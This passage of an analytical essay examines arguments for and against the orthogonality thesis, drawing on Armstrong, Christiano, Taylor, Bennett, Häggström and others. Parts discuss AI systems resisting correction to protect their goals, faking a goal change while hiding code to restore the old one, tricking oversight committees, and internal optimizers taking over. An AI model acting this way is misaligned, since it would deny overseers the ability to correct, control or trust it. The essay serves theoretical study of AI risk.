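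The thought experiment shows that a best feasible paperclip program exists, but not that it is superintelligent. A computer with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many programs. Each would lead to some expected number of paperclips, so at least one scores highest, and an unlimited designer could find it by checking them all. (The designer can't be AIXI, which maximizes only reward, but it could be a supercomputer already given the laws of physics.) But the best program available may still be bad at its task, just as the best program for predicting fair coin tosses is right only half the time. If some hidden link between intelligence and goals limited every feasible paperclip maximizer to low intelligence, the program the designer found would have low intelligence too.

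Armstrong tries to make up the difference by listing what a critic has to accept. Anyone who holds that no efficient real-world agent could have goal G must also hold that:

- a being with unlimited intelligence, time and resources, which had goal G and tried to design such an agent, would fail;
- a human society would fail too, even with strong motivation, huge resources and a million years to work on it;
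- a rich human society that badly wanted G could not achieve it, because the society would itself be an efficient agent with that goal, and the same goes for any society of aliens;
- no pattern of rewards could train such an agent, and no environment could cause one to evolve.

Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, but he also says that they all follow from the critic's original claim. They therefore show how much that claim implies, but they are not separate reasons to reject it. A mathematician who knows that there is no largest prime must also believe that no civilisation will find one in a million years, and the second belief gives her no reason to doubt the first. The claim about societies carries more weight than the others because there is some evidence about it. Societies have organised themselves around conquest, building tombs and saving souls, and they did not obviously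 become worse at engineering when they changed from one goal to another.

### Being paid for paperclips

Yudkowsky's payment test, in which aliens pay for paperclips, gives a reason to expect that the best paperclip program would be good at making them. A superintelligence with humane goals could earn the payment far better than people could, so a machine of that size can plan for paperclips. Yudkowsky infers that a machine that wants paperclips for their own sake could plan at least as well.

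This inference has a gap, since the paid agent needs a payer and the paperclip maximizer has none. Armstrong describes two ways to fill it, one of which is to put the payer inside the machine. He observes that a person with a gun to their head will put great effort into whatever task the gunman sets, and is no less intelligent than before. Similarly, one part of a program could measure progress toward G and threaten to erase another part, which needs only to value its own survival. The part making the threat can be fairly stupid, because it only checks results. The whole program then pursues G with the full intelligence of the threatened part.

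The other way is to trick a superintelligence into pursuing G. Suppose every superintelligence were humane. Someone could still promise one of them a great benefit to humanity tomorrow if it makes paperclips today, switch it off in the evening, and start a fresh copy with the same promise the next morning. To rule this out, a critic has to hold that an algorithm can work toward G for a day if it will be left running afterwards, but that no algorithm can do the same work if it will be switched off.

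A superintelligence might fake the gunman's measurements or see through the promise. Armstrong admits a similar weakness in another scheme, in which a large committee of human-level AIs checks everything a superintelligence does. The committee would fail if the superintelligence were so far beyond human level that it could trick or seduce any group of human-level minds. These schemes therefore make a good case that moderately superhuman paperclip machines are possible, but a weaker case that the most intelligent machines possible could have the same goal.

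In *the obliqueness thesis*, Jessica Taylor (2024), who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety theory group, gives a version of the payment test that is harder to dismiss. It places the payment in the far future and perhaps in another universe. The agent cannot check, so it can keep believing in the payment without ignoring any evidence. Taylor accepts that people with such a belief would want a great many paperclips. Such an agent would behave almost exactly like one that wanted paperclips for their own sake, and it is hard to see why replacing its belief about the aliens with a direct score for paperclips would make it less intelligent.

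A critic commenting on the Arbital entry objects that the test is about how hard it is to achieve a goal, while the thesis is about how hard it is to have one. The critic is right, so the test applies only to the first premise. An agent could be very good at planning how to make paperclips and still find it difficult to keep wanting them.

### An oracle and a simple chooser

In Armstrong's most direct argument, described earlier, a human-level AI that wants paperclips consults an oracle about each action it might take. Any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions, and Armstrong thinks it would be very odd if only agents with a few special goals had this ability and lost it as soon as those goals changed.

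When computing power is limited, the combined machine is limited by the lesser AI, which can submit only plans that a human-level mind would think of. The machine therefore applies its superhuman foresight only to human-level ideas. Submitting more plans would help only slowly. At one question per second, a million plans take about twelve days, and a million is a tiny fraction of the plans a superintelligence might consider.

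The lesser AI could instead ask the oracle, "Which plan would yield a great many paperclips?" This is a factual question too, as Yudkowsky points out, but it can be much harder to answer than how many paperclips a given plan would yield. Checking that a number opens a combination lock takes a moment, while finding the number may take days. A critic could therefore grant that an oracle could check plans but deny that any oracle could find them. The critic would still need a reason why a feasible oracle could find plans for humane ends but not for paperclips. The general difficulty of search doesn't provide one, because finding good plans for curing diseases is hard in the same way.

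This makes the oracle the best of Armstrong's arguments for weak orthogonality. It gives much less support to the strong form, because a machine that has to pass every question from one part to another could easily be slower than one whose parts developed together.

### What a strange goal might cost

Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this loss of efficiency in the comments on the Arbital entry. Christiano asked whether "arbitrarily powerful" agents included a dumb search running on an enormous computer. He thought they didn't, at least if "can exist" meant physically possible, because physical resources are limited. The claim then has to be about how much an agent achieves with the resources it has, and Christiano called 99% confidence in that claim "clearly crazy".

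Christiano suggested several ways in which the strong thesis could fail. A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, some of which are good at getting themselves copied whether or not they serve the agent's goal. An agent with a fixed goal would have to spend effort on suppressing them. An agent content to let its character drift with these competitive pressures could save the effort. (*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes a related claim about competition between whole agents: its author expects the advantage to go to goals that favour intelligence itself.)

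It is also possible that some of the most useful algorithms naturally optimize what an agent senses, and that redirecting them toward things in the outside world uses up a constant share of its resources. Christiano's version of the strong thesis requires an agent's efficiency to approach 100% as it grows, and a constant proportional loss would prevent that.

Christiano's remaining suggestion is that complex goals may use more of an agent's resources than simple ones, because information about the goal has to reach the places where it is needed. If an agent devotes only a ten-millionth of a percent of its storage and internal communication to its goal, most of its small-scale activity cannot depend on the goal in any detail. But that activity may have to reflect the goal to work well, much as clerks in a large company need to know something about what the company makes. A designer might shorten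 a complex goal by referring to it indirectly, as in "whatever is written in that envelope", but even the reference could take up more space than the simplest goals.

These suggestions explain why Christiano thinks most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news. They would favour agents that want to spread themselves, control their own sensations, or achieve something very simple. Human values are complicated and mostly concern the outside world, so they would be among the first to be disadvantaged. None of the failures Christiano lists favours kindness, so they don't support the hope that limits on computing will make superintelligence kind.

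He did not think a small loss of efficiency would be a disaster. In his rough model, two projects race to take over the world, and the productivity of each varies randomly, typically by a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time. The handicap matters more if the race is long enough for luck to average out, or if there are many competitors. He worried more that someone would carelessly judge an approach to be 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective. He also said his examples mattered less than the general point that nobody understands these systems well.

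Yudkowsky's entry puts the burden of proof on those who reject orthogonality. Researchers have described designs for agents that can reason about themselves and their successors and that accept any utility function. In early 2017 the latest of these designs needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered, which is far too much to be practical. Someone who thinks that all AIs will come to value life has to claim that engineers can make such a design efficient at finding policies that protect life, but never at finding policies that make paperclips. This is a fair challenge to moral optimists, but it doesn't answer Christiano, whose argument needs only some differences in efficiency between goals and who doesn't expect those differences to favour life.

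His doubts don't count against the weak thesis. If the best feasible machine is far enough above human level, a paperclip maximizer half as efficient will still be a superintelligence.

### Deciding what is relevant

Francis Heylighen's August 2026 paper, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes a more sweeping argument about search, starting from the number of options a planner faces. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes roughly 4 × 10^88 sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms. The real world has even more possibilities, since there is no limit to what might happen next. An agent that first built a neutral model of everything and then scored every possible plan would never act. This is a version of the frame problem in AI.

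Heylighen argues that living things avoid being overwhelmed by possibilities because their values determine what they notice. An animal can spit out a bitter berry without working out what the poison would do to it. Evolution has given it thousands of quick internal tests that stand in for the risk of death, including bitterness, pain, fear and hunger, and these direct its attention before any planning begins. Language models have picked up similar implicit values from human writing. He concludes that knowledge and values cannot be separated, and that a machine with one overriding objective would be overwhelmed by possibilities. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, for instance, it would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds and sunspots, and every way its remedies might interfere with one another.

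He is right that a capable machine needs a way to pick out promising plans early, and that this must reflect the machine's goal. Chess programs, for example, estimate how good a position is for winning and follow up the promising ones, rather than examining 10^88 sequences. If someone changed only the final scoring of a strong program, so that it now aimed to lose all its pieces, it would play badly because it would still pick out positions that are good for winning. The separation in the pseudocode does break down here, and replacing *U* in a finished machine of this kind could wreck it.

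But the same learning procedure could train a new program for the new aim, and that program would pick out what matters for losing as well as the old one did for winning. Heylighen would answer that chess is a closed world, and that rules of thumb learned in one domain do not carry over to everything else. That is a reason to expect general intelligence to be difficult, but it applies equally to a machine that builds hospitals. Rust and termites matter to anyone who wants a factory to stay standing, and an engineer working for the aliens' money would notice them. Solving the frame problem requires values that guide attention, but they need not be human or moral. The values in Heylighen's own account of evolution aim at survival and reproduction.

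*orthogonality is expensive* presents a more moderate form of the worry, which it credits to a researcher named Beren. A system that can pursue any goal equally well cannot take full advantage of the patterns that recur in one kind of task. Designers therefore have to trade generality against specialisation, and full orthogonality sacrifices the most efficiency. This may well be true of single systems, but the orthogonality thesis is about the whole range of possible systems. That range can include a different specialist for each goal, such as a paperclip maximizer specialised in making paperclips.

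Both arguments count against strong orthogonality if it means that a designer can change a working machine's goal without extra work. They count much less against it if it means only that a paperclip maximizer could be about as good as its rivals after comparable training. Neither argument counts against the weak thesis, and Heylighen comes close to granting it in his conclusion. He warns that AI agents competing to copy themselves could evolve values that conflict with human ones, and that their intelligence would make them much more dangerous than computer viruses.

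### Whether beliefs and values come apart at all

Taylor's obliqueness thesis is the most developed case against a clean division between beliefs and values. Taylor rejects both strong orthogonality and the opposite view, called the diagonality thesis, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. In Taylor's view, greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without fully determining them, and no part of the agent keeps those values fixed while another part learns.

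She interprets the strong thesis as a claim about the length of programs:

```
length(agent)  ≈  length(intelligence) + length(goal) + a constant
```

Taylor argues that this fails when a goal can reuse concepts that the agent needs for thinking anyway. A mind built around abstract algebra, for example, could hold algebraic values with very little extra code. She is right, but reuse cannot save much more than the length of the goal's own description. If the goal takes up 10,000 bits in a program of ten billion, reuse can shorten the program by about one part in a million. That could still matter a great deal if programs are drawn at random with a bias towards short ones. Such small differences may be important for forecasting what superintelligences will be like, which is Taylor's main interest, but they do not prevent anybody from writing the longer program.

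Taylor also makes an argument about the consistency of an agent's preferences. Ideal reasoning about probability and utility takes far too much computing in a complex world, so simple minds can only approximate it, and their preferences will often be inconsistent. An agent with circular preferences will pay a little for each exchange around the circle and end up with what it had at the start, but less money. More intelligent agents will tend to get rid of such preferences. Taylor concludes that intelligence and values are correlated, and that even the weak thesis is in doubt, because badly inconsistent values limit how intelligent an agent can be. This argument does rule out combining high intelligence with badly inconsistent values, but wanting as many paperclips as possible is consistent.

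Taylor next argues that beliefs and values are interchangeable to some extent. Suppose two machines must each choose between two mines. If the region is rich in ore, mine X yields 100 paperclips and mine Y yields none. If the region is poor, X yields none and Y yields 80.

| | Probability that the region is rich | Value of a paperclip (rich / poor region) | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
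| Machine 1 | 1/2 | 1 / 1 | 50 | 40 |
| Machine 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 / 1 | 33.3 | 26.7 |

Machine 2 assigns a rich region twice the probability of a poor one, but values paperclips in the rich region half as much. Because its scores are all two-thirds of Machine 1's, the two machines make the same choice here and in every similar case. An observer who sees only their choices cannot tell which machine has which beliefs. Taylor reasons that since strong orthogonality is implausible for beliefs, it is probably false for values as well.

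She rightly considers this weaker than the argument about coherence. The example shows that an agent's choices do not reveal how to divide its mind into beliefs and values, but someone who inspects the inside of the machines can read their forecasts, which differ. The equivalence also gives some support to the weak thesis, because it implies that for an agent that makes paperclips because it believes distant aliens will reward it, there is a corresponding agent that makes them because it values them. Taylor replies that a more intelligent agent would revise its beliefs about what the aliens reward. But the corresponding agent has no such beliefs to revise.

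Taylor's favourite model of limited reasoning is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It simulates a betting market in which more and more programs trade on the statements and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements can never be settled, and their probabilities can end up almost anywhere, so reasoners who use the algorithm need not all agree. But even these probabilities shift as the market runs, because they have to become consistent with everything else. If a designer added "utility" to the system as an extra symbol, the probabilities of statements about it would shift too.

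The last step holds only if the designer leaves the symbol "utility" partly undefined, so that the machine has to find out what it means and can revise its answer. If utility is defined as a count of paperclips, the machine will change its estimates of the count, and therefore its plans, but not what it is counting. Taylor has shown that values drift in one attractive design for a reasoner with limited computing power. This is evidence against the strong thesis, but to threaten the weak thesis she would have to show that values drift in every such design.

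Taylor's evidence about practice is more worrying. When people design an AI around a simple division into beliefs and values and then imagine giving it vast computing power, they often find that it could fail in the same way. While searching through possible programs, the AI comes across one with its own goals, and that program takes over. Alignment researchers call such programs optimization daemons. Taylor infers that a workable division, if there is one, will look very different from the obvious one. Installing a chosen goal would then be much harder than it looks in the pseudocode. But such a takeover would produce a capable machine with goals that nobody chose, and there is little reason to expect those goals to be moral.

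Taylor writes that obliqueness does not imply that moral realists are right or that superintelligences will be good. She roughly guesses that intelligence and values are only three degrees apart, which is almost diagonal, but adds that it is unclear what question she is guessing the answer to. Even if she is right, the guess doesn't settle which values greater intelligence would lead to.

### Goals in outdated concepts

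People describe goals in terms of what they think exists, and a more intelligent agent will change its mind about what exists. A commenter on the Arbital entry asked whether there could be a superintelligence that maximizes phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Such an agent would have to give up its goal, replace phlogiston with something else, or pursue what it knows to be impossible. The commenter suspected that paperclips have a milder form of the same problem. Once a paperclip maximizer learns that static electricity can hold sheets of paper together, it has to decide whether a static charge counts as a paperclip.

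Taylor argues from cases like this that when better theories replace old concepts, there may be no natural way to translate a utility function from the old concepts into the new ones. MIRI researchers have proposed methods of translation, but Taylor finds them unsatisfactory and doubts that a good one exists. She thinks wanting paperclips seems natural at around human intelligence and less natural above it. If she is right, an agent's intelligence affects its goals by changing its concepts.

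The argument does show that an agent cannot always keep a goal unchanged through a scientific revolution. Sometimes it must make a choice that the facts don't settle, such as whether to count the static charge. This is a difficulty for strong orthogonality because it makes some goals harder to hold than others, for reasons mostly unrelated to how hard they are to achieve.

How a concept fails matters for the weak thesis. A goal defined in terms of phlogiston clearly fails, but the weak thesis never covered goals that no policy could bring about. Other concepts survive the theory first used to explain them. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought heat was a fluid called caloric, and people still wanted warm houses after that theory was abandoned. Paperclips are more like warm houses, since physics describes what they are made of without showing that they don't exist. A designer who already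 knows the physics can also write the definition in its terms, including a ruling on static electricity. The definition's boundaries might be arbitrary, but the machine only has to apply them.

Human values are harder to translate. As Taylor notes, evolution probably gave people desires for things like food and social acceptance before anyone knew any physics, and nobody knows how to restate those desires in terms of physics. As in Christiano's examples, the goals most at risk from limits on translation are the ones people would like a superintelligence to have.

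### A machine that is part of its own world

In the post *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*, the pseudonymous writer lsusr tries to widen one of Armstrong's exceptions. Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. lsusr argues that any goal about the physical world refers to the agent's intelligence indirectly, since a powerful AI is an important part of that world and must include itself in its world model.

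Next, lsusr treats the machine as two optimizers. One improves the world model by reducing prediction errors, and the other searches for actions that score high on the objective. If the world model were much smarter than the search, it could make its predictions come true by feeding the search misleading information. A much smarter search could tamper with the world model so that everything seemed to be going well. To prevent this tampering, lsusr claims, the designer must write "don't break the world model" into the objective, and so a powerful AI cannot have just any objective.

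One commenter replied that an accurate world model is useful for almost any goal, so the objective need not mention it. The paperclip machine would reject a plan to falsify its own memory for the same reason it would reject the photograph of paperclips, which is that neither would make any paperclips. Its present model also predicts that false memories would spoil its later planning. Another reader objected that the post treats the parts of a machine as agents in conflict. To deceive the search on purpose, the world model would already have to be a complete agent, with an accurate picture of the world, a false one to show to the search, and a way to choose between falsehoods.

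lsusr later restated the point without the conflict: an optimizer inside the world has to aim at an accurate model and at a better world, both at once. Even if the first aim had to be a final goal, the exception would be a small one. A machine that wanted paperclips and an accurate world model would be as dangerous to people as one that wanted paperclips alone. The argument leaves both forms of the thesis standing for ordinary goals, though it is a useful warning to designers that a machine able to act on the world can also act on itself.

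### Bennett's argument from the body

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett claims to refute the orthogonality thesis. He starts from AIXI's dependence on the universal computer that determines which programs count as short. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much a bad choice of computer can harm AIXI's performance.

For any policy that a computer could follow, such as "always turn left", Leike and Hutter construct a universal computer on which AIXI is almost certain from the start that a single departure from the policy will bring zero reward forever. A number ε sets how certain it is. If ε is 0.01, AIXI gives this hellish environment a probability of 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, AIXI then expects at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099, from turning right, even if turning right would actually bring the maximum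 reward. So AIXI turns left as long as it expects a reward above 0.01 from doing so. While it keeps turning left, the hellish environment looks exactly like an ordinary one, so AIXI never sees evidence against it.

They also prove that, with the wrong computer, AIXI's score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. The optimality that Hutter claimed for AIXI is trivial, because every policy has it in the class of all computable environments, even the policy of an agent that ignores everything it sees.

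*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett 2023) argues that it makes no sense to ask how intelligent a program is by itself, because its effects depend on the machine that interprets it and on the world. If the program is *f*₁, the interpreter *f*₂ and the world *f*₃, then what happens is *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)). Bennett compares people who talk about intelligent software to Descartes, who thought of the mind as a separate substance that acts on the body. *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* (Bennett 2025) adds that the interpreter is a kind of body and that every body favours some goals over others. Since intelligence also depends on the body, Bennett concludes that intelligence and goals "are not independent".

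The conclusion is correct in the sense that Bennett gives it. A robot arm is better suited to bending wire than to swimming, and a program with a particular body will be more effective at some goals than at others. But neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky claimed independence in this sense. The weak thesis says that for each goal there is *some* highly intelligent agent, and whoever builds the agent may choose the body along with the program. Such an agent is easier to find if, as Bennett himself says, every policy can be optimal with the right body. In his 2023 formalism the environment favors no task, and the bias comes from what he calls the abstraction layer, roughly the vocabulary that a particular computer or body makes available, so a designer who wants paperclips can pick a layer that suits paperclips.

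Bennett directed his refutation at the "strong orthogonality thesis" in the first version of his abstract and dropped the word "strong" in the second. Even the strong form, as Yudkowsky states it, would be threatened only if every physically possible body put a paperclip maker at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to how hard paperclips are to make. Bennett's examples do not show this. The dogmatic computer that traps AIXI is equally bad for an agent rewarded for feeding the hungry, if "always turn left" happens to lead away from them.

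Designers can also alleviate the problem by giving AIXI an extra drive to explore, according to Leike and Hutter. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. In the example above, such an agent would act on something other than the hellish hypothesis about one time in a hundred. It would probably turn right eventually, and if nothing terrible happened, it would lose the dogma and keep its goal.

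## Whether the agent would keep its goal after reflecting on it

A machine that is very good at planning how to make paperclips might still stop wanting to make them after reflecting on that goal. People give up careers, hobbies and religions after thinking them over, and a superintelligence could think far more thoroughly. If reflection always led it to drop a pointless goal, the build argument's second premise, that the objective stays as the designers set it, would be false. Defenders of the premise reply that an agent judges any new goal by the goal it already has.

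### Judging a new goal by the old one

In the standard illustration, someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to murder people. He knows that he would murder contentedly after taking it, but he has to decide now, while he still opposes murder. He refuses because the pill would lead to more murders.

The paperclip machine would reason in the same way. Suppose it expects to make 1,000 paperclips a year for ten years, and someone suggests that it rewrite *U* to count healthy wetlands instead. The program listed earlier would evaluate "rewrite *U*" like any other policy. The world model predicts that after the rewrite the machine would restore wetlands and make no paperclips. The machine still has its original *U* when it compares the options, so it scores the rewrite 0 and carrying on 10,000. The world model may also predict that the machine would be glad of the change afterwards,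 but the original *U* gives no points for that.

Bostrom calls this tendency "goal-content integrity". It is one case of his instrumental convergence thesis, according to which some means, such as survival, better technology and more resources, serve so many different final goals that many intelligent agents will probably adopt them. He thinks keeping one's goal is in a sense more basic than survival, because when a program can copy itself, the loss of one copy does little to set back its goal as long as another copy pursues it. The argument applies only to final goals, since an agent will change its instrumental goals whenever it learns of better means.

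Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal:

- **Social signalling.** Others may refuse to deal with an agent that would break its promises. If they can inspect its goals, it may gain by making promise-keeping a final goal and letting them check.
- **Others' preferences.** Someone may care what the agent wants, and the agent may have reason to please or frustrate them.
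- **Preferences about its own goals.** An agent might have the final goal of becoming compassionate, for example.
- **Storage costs.** If part of *U* takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision, the agent may delete it.

In each case the change serves the agent's present goal. An agent that wants to become compassionate might well end up kinder, but it had to want that first.

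Researchers disagree about how widely the tendency holds. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow studied a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and found it only somewhat more likely not to want those desires changed. Sharadin (2024) argues that neither of two accounts of what it means to "promote" a goal supports the frightening conclusions that people draw from instrumental convergence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that an agent can value keeping its options open without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. These are good reasons to doubt that nearly every superintelligence would protect its goal whatever the consequences. However, the build argument requires only that one machine that keeps its goal is possible.

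### Three ways to score the future

Whether a machine keeps its goal depends on how it evaluates the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent that can rewrite themselves. A *hedonistic* agent evaluates each future moment by the goal it will have then. An *ignorant* agent uses its current goal, but plans as if rewriting itself would not change its future behaviour. A *realistic* agent also uses its current goal, and correctly predicts how rewriting itself would change its behaviour.

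Suppose a machine makes 100 paperclips a day and has ten days left. On the first day, while making that day's paperclips, it can rewrite its objective so that every day scores 1,000 whatever happens. If it did, it would make no more paperclips after that day.

| Agent | Score for keeping *U* | Score for rewriting *U* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1,000 | 10,000 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 1,000 | 1,000 | Indifferent |
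| Realistic | 1,000 | 100 | Keeps |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with a best policy will replace it only with policies that do equally well by its original objective. If the agent switched to a policy that would act worse in some situation it might meet, the switch would lower its expected score, so a best policy would not include it. Hibbard had already proved that an agent would not change its utility function if it modified itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

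*Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its example, a machine that solves a sliding-tile puzzle discovers that it can set its own utility to infinity, does so, and never moves another tile. Designers could try to lock the objective, but a superintelligence could by definition defeat any lock they thought of. This argument assumes that the machine scores the future hedonistically. A realistic machine needs no lock, because it can predict that the change would leave the puzzle unsolved. Even a hedonistic machine might not be harmless, since Everitt and colleagues warn that it might care only about surviving to enjoy its score, which could make it hard to stop.

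Their theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and it covers changes to the objective but not tampering with the evidence, such as holding the photograph in front of the camera. It also doesn't help designers who chose the wrong objective, because the agent will resist correction. *The Veto Variable* (2026) infers from this and related work that such an agent has reason to treat the people who enforce its goal as another part of the environment to shape.

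Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, observe that an agent is instrumentally irrational when it fails to take the means to a goal it has. An agent that abandons its goal today no longer has that goal when it fails to achieve it tomorrow, so they argue that it was not irrational at any time. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic responds with an example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. The critic says she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent one.

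The critic seems right, since pressing the button is as much a means to a blue wall as buying the paint. But the build argument does not depend on whether the critic is right. Designers can write a program that scores all future days with today's objective, and it will keep that objective whether or not changing it would be irrational. One of the paper's authors accepts in the same discussion that an AI might preserve its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality.

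### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that all such arguments describe an agent too limited to be a superintelligence. They reconstruct the case for danger from AI as two premises, the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

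To escape human control, a machine needs *general* intelligence, the kind humans have and more of it. A Go program with only *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end, may never consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it has to notice that it can't win if someone switches it off. But a machine that can think about the world outside the game, they argue, could also ask whether winning at Go is worth so much. They see no principled reason why it could think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" but not "some things are more important than me winning at Go". On this argument, the orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, which is too narrow to be dangerous, but is doubtful for the general intelligence a machine would need to escape human control.

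Müller and Cannon consider four reasons a superintelligence might keep pursuing its original goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to but never do so, reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but fail to act on the revision. Müller and Cannon find all four unpromising, because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, concedes that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since it can do whatever thinking humans can do, and that it would act on whatever goal it ended up with. How often it would reflect on its final goal is an open question. But being able to reconsider a goal does not give it a motive to change that goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would need a standard of "better" to decide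 whether preserving ecosystems is a better goal, and while it is deliberating, its standard is still the number of paperclips.

He also separates two senses in which a thought may be "accessible". The machine can *consider* the claim that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal. Whether it can *conclude* that the claim is true depends on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false, and intelligence helps the machine reject it. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments", the machine can see that the claim is true and have no reason to care.

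Häggström's reply is sound as far as it goes. In Müller and Cannon's own example of general intelligence, a general, unlike a foot soldier, may decide to lose a battle to win the war. She is reconsidering a means to her goal, but she doesn't question whether the war is worth winning.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine could not rise above its narrow view. Häggström answered that such a machine would never have had the goal of maximizing paperclips. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a stable goal of maximizing paperclips is possible. The circularity would be serious if the machine's behaviour were the only evidence of its goal. In the build argument, however, the designers write *U* themselves,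 and the program contains no other standard by which *U* could be judged bad. A critic has to explain where another standard would come from. The obvious candidate is a moral truth that motivates anyone who understands it, and Häggström grants that his reply would fail if there were one.

### Agents with vague or conflicting goals

Müller and Cannon also give the example of an adult who lets a child win at chess so that both enjoy the game. The adult wanted more than victory from the start, and people usually have more than one goal in this way. Häggström suggests that people are flexible about their goals partly because they are confused about what they want, so they try one thing after another and are easy to influence. He writes that a drug addict who robs his old mother to buy his next dose is among the best human approximations to a paperclip maximizer.

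A commenter on Armstrong's draft doubted that humans have goals at all in the strict sense. In the commenter's view, they have habits and loosely worded values, which are too weak to make anyone think "I should keep my goal". The commenter suggested that perhaps evolution nearly always produces such agents, and that they can acquire real goals only by doing philosophy.

The argument from the present goal often doesn't settle what such an agent would do. Suppose a machine cares about both paperclips and wetlands, with no fixed rate of exchange between them. If someone proposes a rate of 100 paperclips to the acre, the machine can't work out whether accepting it would score higher, because the score depends on the rate. It has to decide some other way, and a more intelligent machine might decide differently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a related difficulty, that an agent's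 survival may serve one of its goals without serving the whole set. The same is true of keeping a goal unchanged. Bostrom observes that people also change their goals to make them more consistent, and that some choose to have a child because they expect to come to value it for its own sake, even if they don't particularly care for children yet.

So Müller and Cannon are right that reflection could change what some generally intelligent agents want, and Häggström's reply does not show otherwise. But it does not follow that these agents would all come to want the same thing. Following a suggestion of Armstrong's, Häggström pictures a reflective agent's goal as a point moving through the space of possible goals, and asks where it could stop. The orthogonality thesis suggests that it could stop almost anywhere, while the hope that intelligence brings morality suggests a single stopping point.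 There could also be several, in which case the agent's final goal would depend largely on its initial one.

### Changing a goal to win trust

Even an agent with a perfectly precise goal may have reason to give it up when others can see what it wants. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The maximizer obeys, since that leads to more paperclips. (Häggström notes that this seems not to work on an agent that follows functional decision theory, whose designers meant it partly as a defence against blackmail.)

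Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop the idea at length in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. In their opening story, a paperclip maximizer of about human intelligence expects its programmers to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but both sides know that it would break the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' desires. Later it gives a third of the weight to the flourishing of humanity, and so it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

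In most such cases, the agent expects the change to serve its present objective, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its objective. The new objective need not be benevolent. An agent that wants more paperclips and expects to have enemies might visibly adopt a hatred of green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to spite it, which would serve its old objective.

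Miller and colleagues define "weak" and "strong" orthogonality differently from Yudkowsky, whose strong thesis is about efficiency and ease of design. Their strong thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in *any* given environment. Their weak thesis is that each such pair is compatible in *some* environment. They count their examples as evidence against only the strong thesis, because a smarter agent will understand bargaining better and so may choose a different objective. They accept that the full thesis applies to an agent so powerful that it doesn't need to worry about anyone else.

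At the other extreme, they imagine many AIs with the same technology competing for scarce resources, where a slight disadvantage is fatal and nobody can enforce a truce. Each AI devotes a fraction *p* of its objective to being an attractive ally or a dangerous enemy, and the rest to what it originally wanted. If a higher *p* always brings more resources, competition drives *p* toward 1. The survivors may end up with nearly the same objective, but it will be suited to survival, and any match with morality will be incidental.

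These cases show that premise 2 is false for some machines. They also offer some hope, because an AI that has to earn people's trust while it is weak might come to care about them for their own sake. But the change depends on who has power over the machine, and a cruel master could pressure it into adopting a cruel goal in the same way. The machine would also serve its old objective better by only pretending to change. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might hide a virus near its code to restore the old objective later, and that other agents would look for such tricks.

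A series of changes can also work against the original goal. In one example, a paperclip maximizer adds thumbtacks to its objective to seal an alliance. A stronger agent that favors thumbtacks and opposes paperclips then threatens war. The allies adopt its objective because the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips, so the original maximizer now aims to abolish paperclips. A more careful maximizer would have added thumbtacks only along with a rule against any later change that was bad by its original objective.

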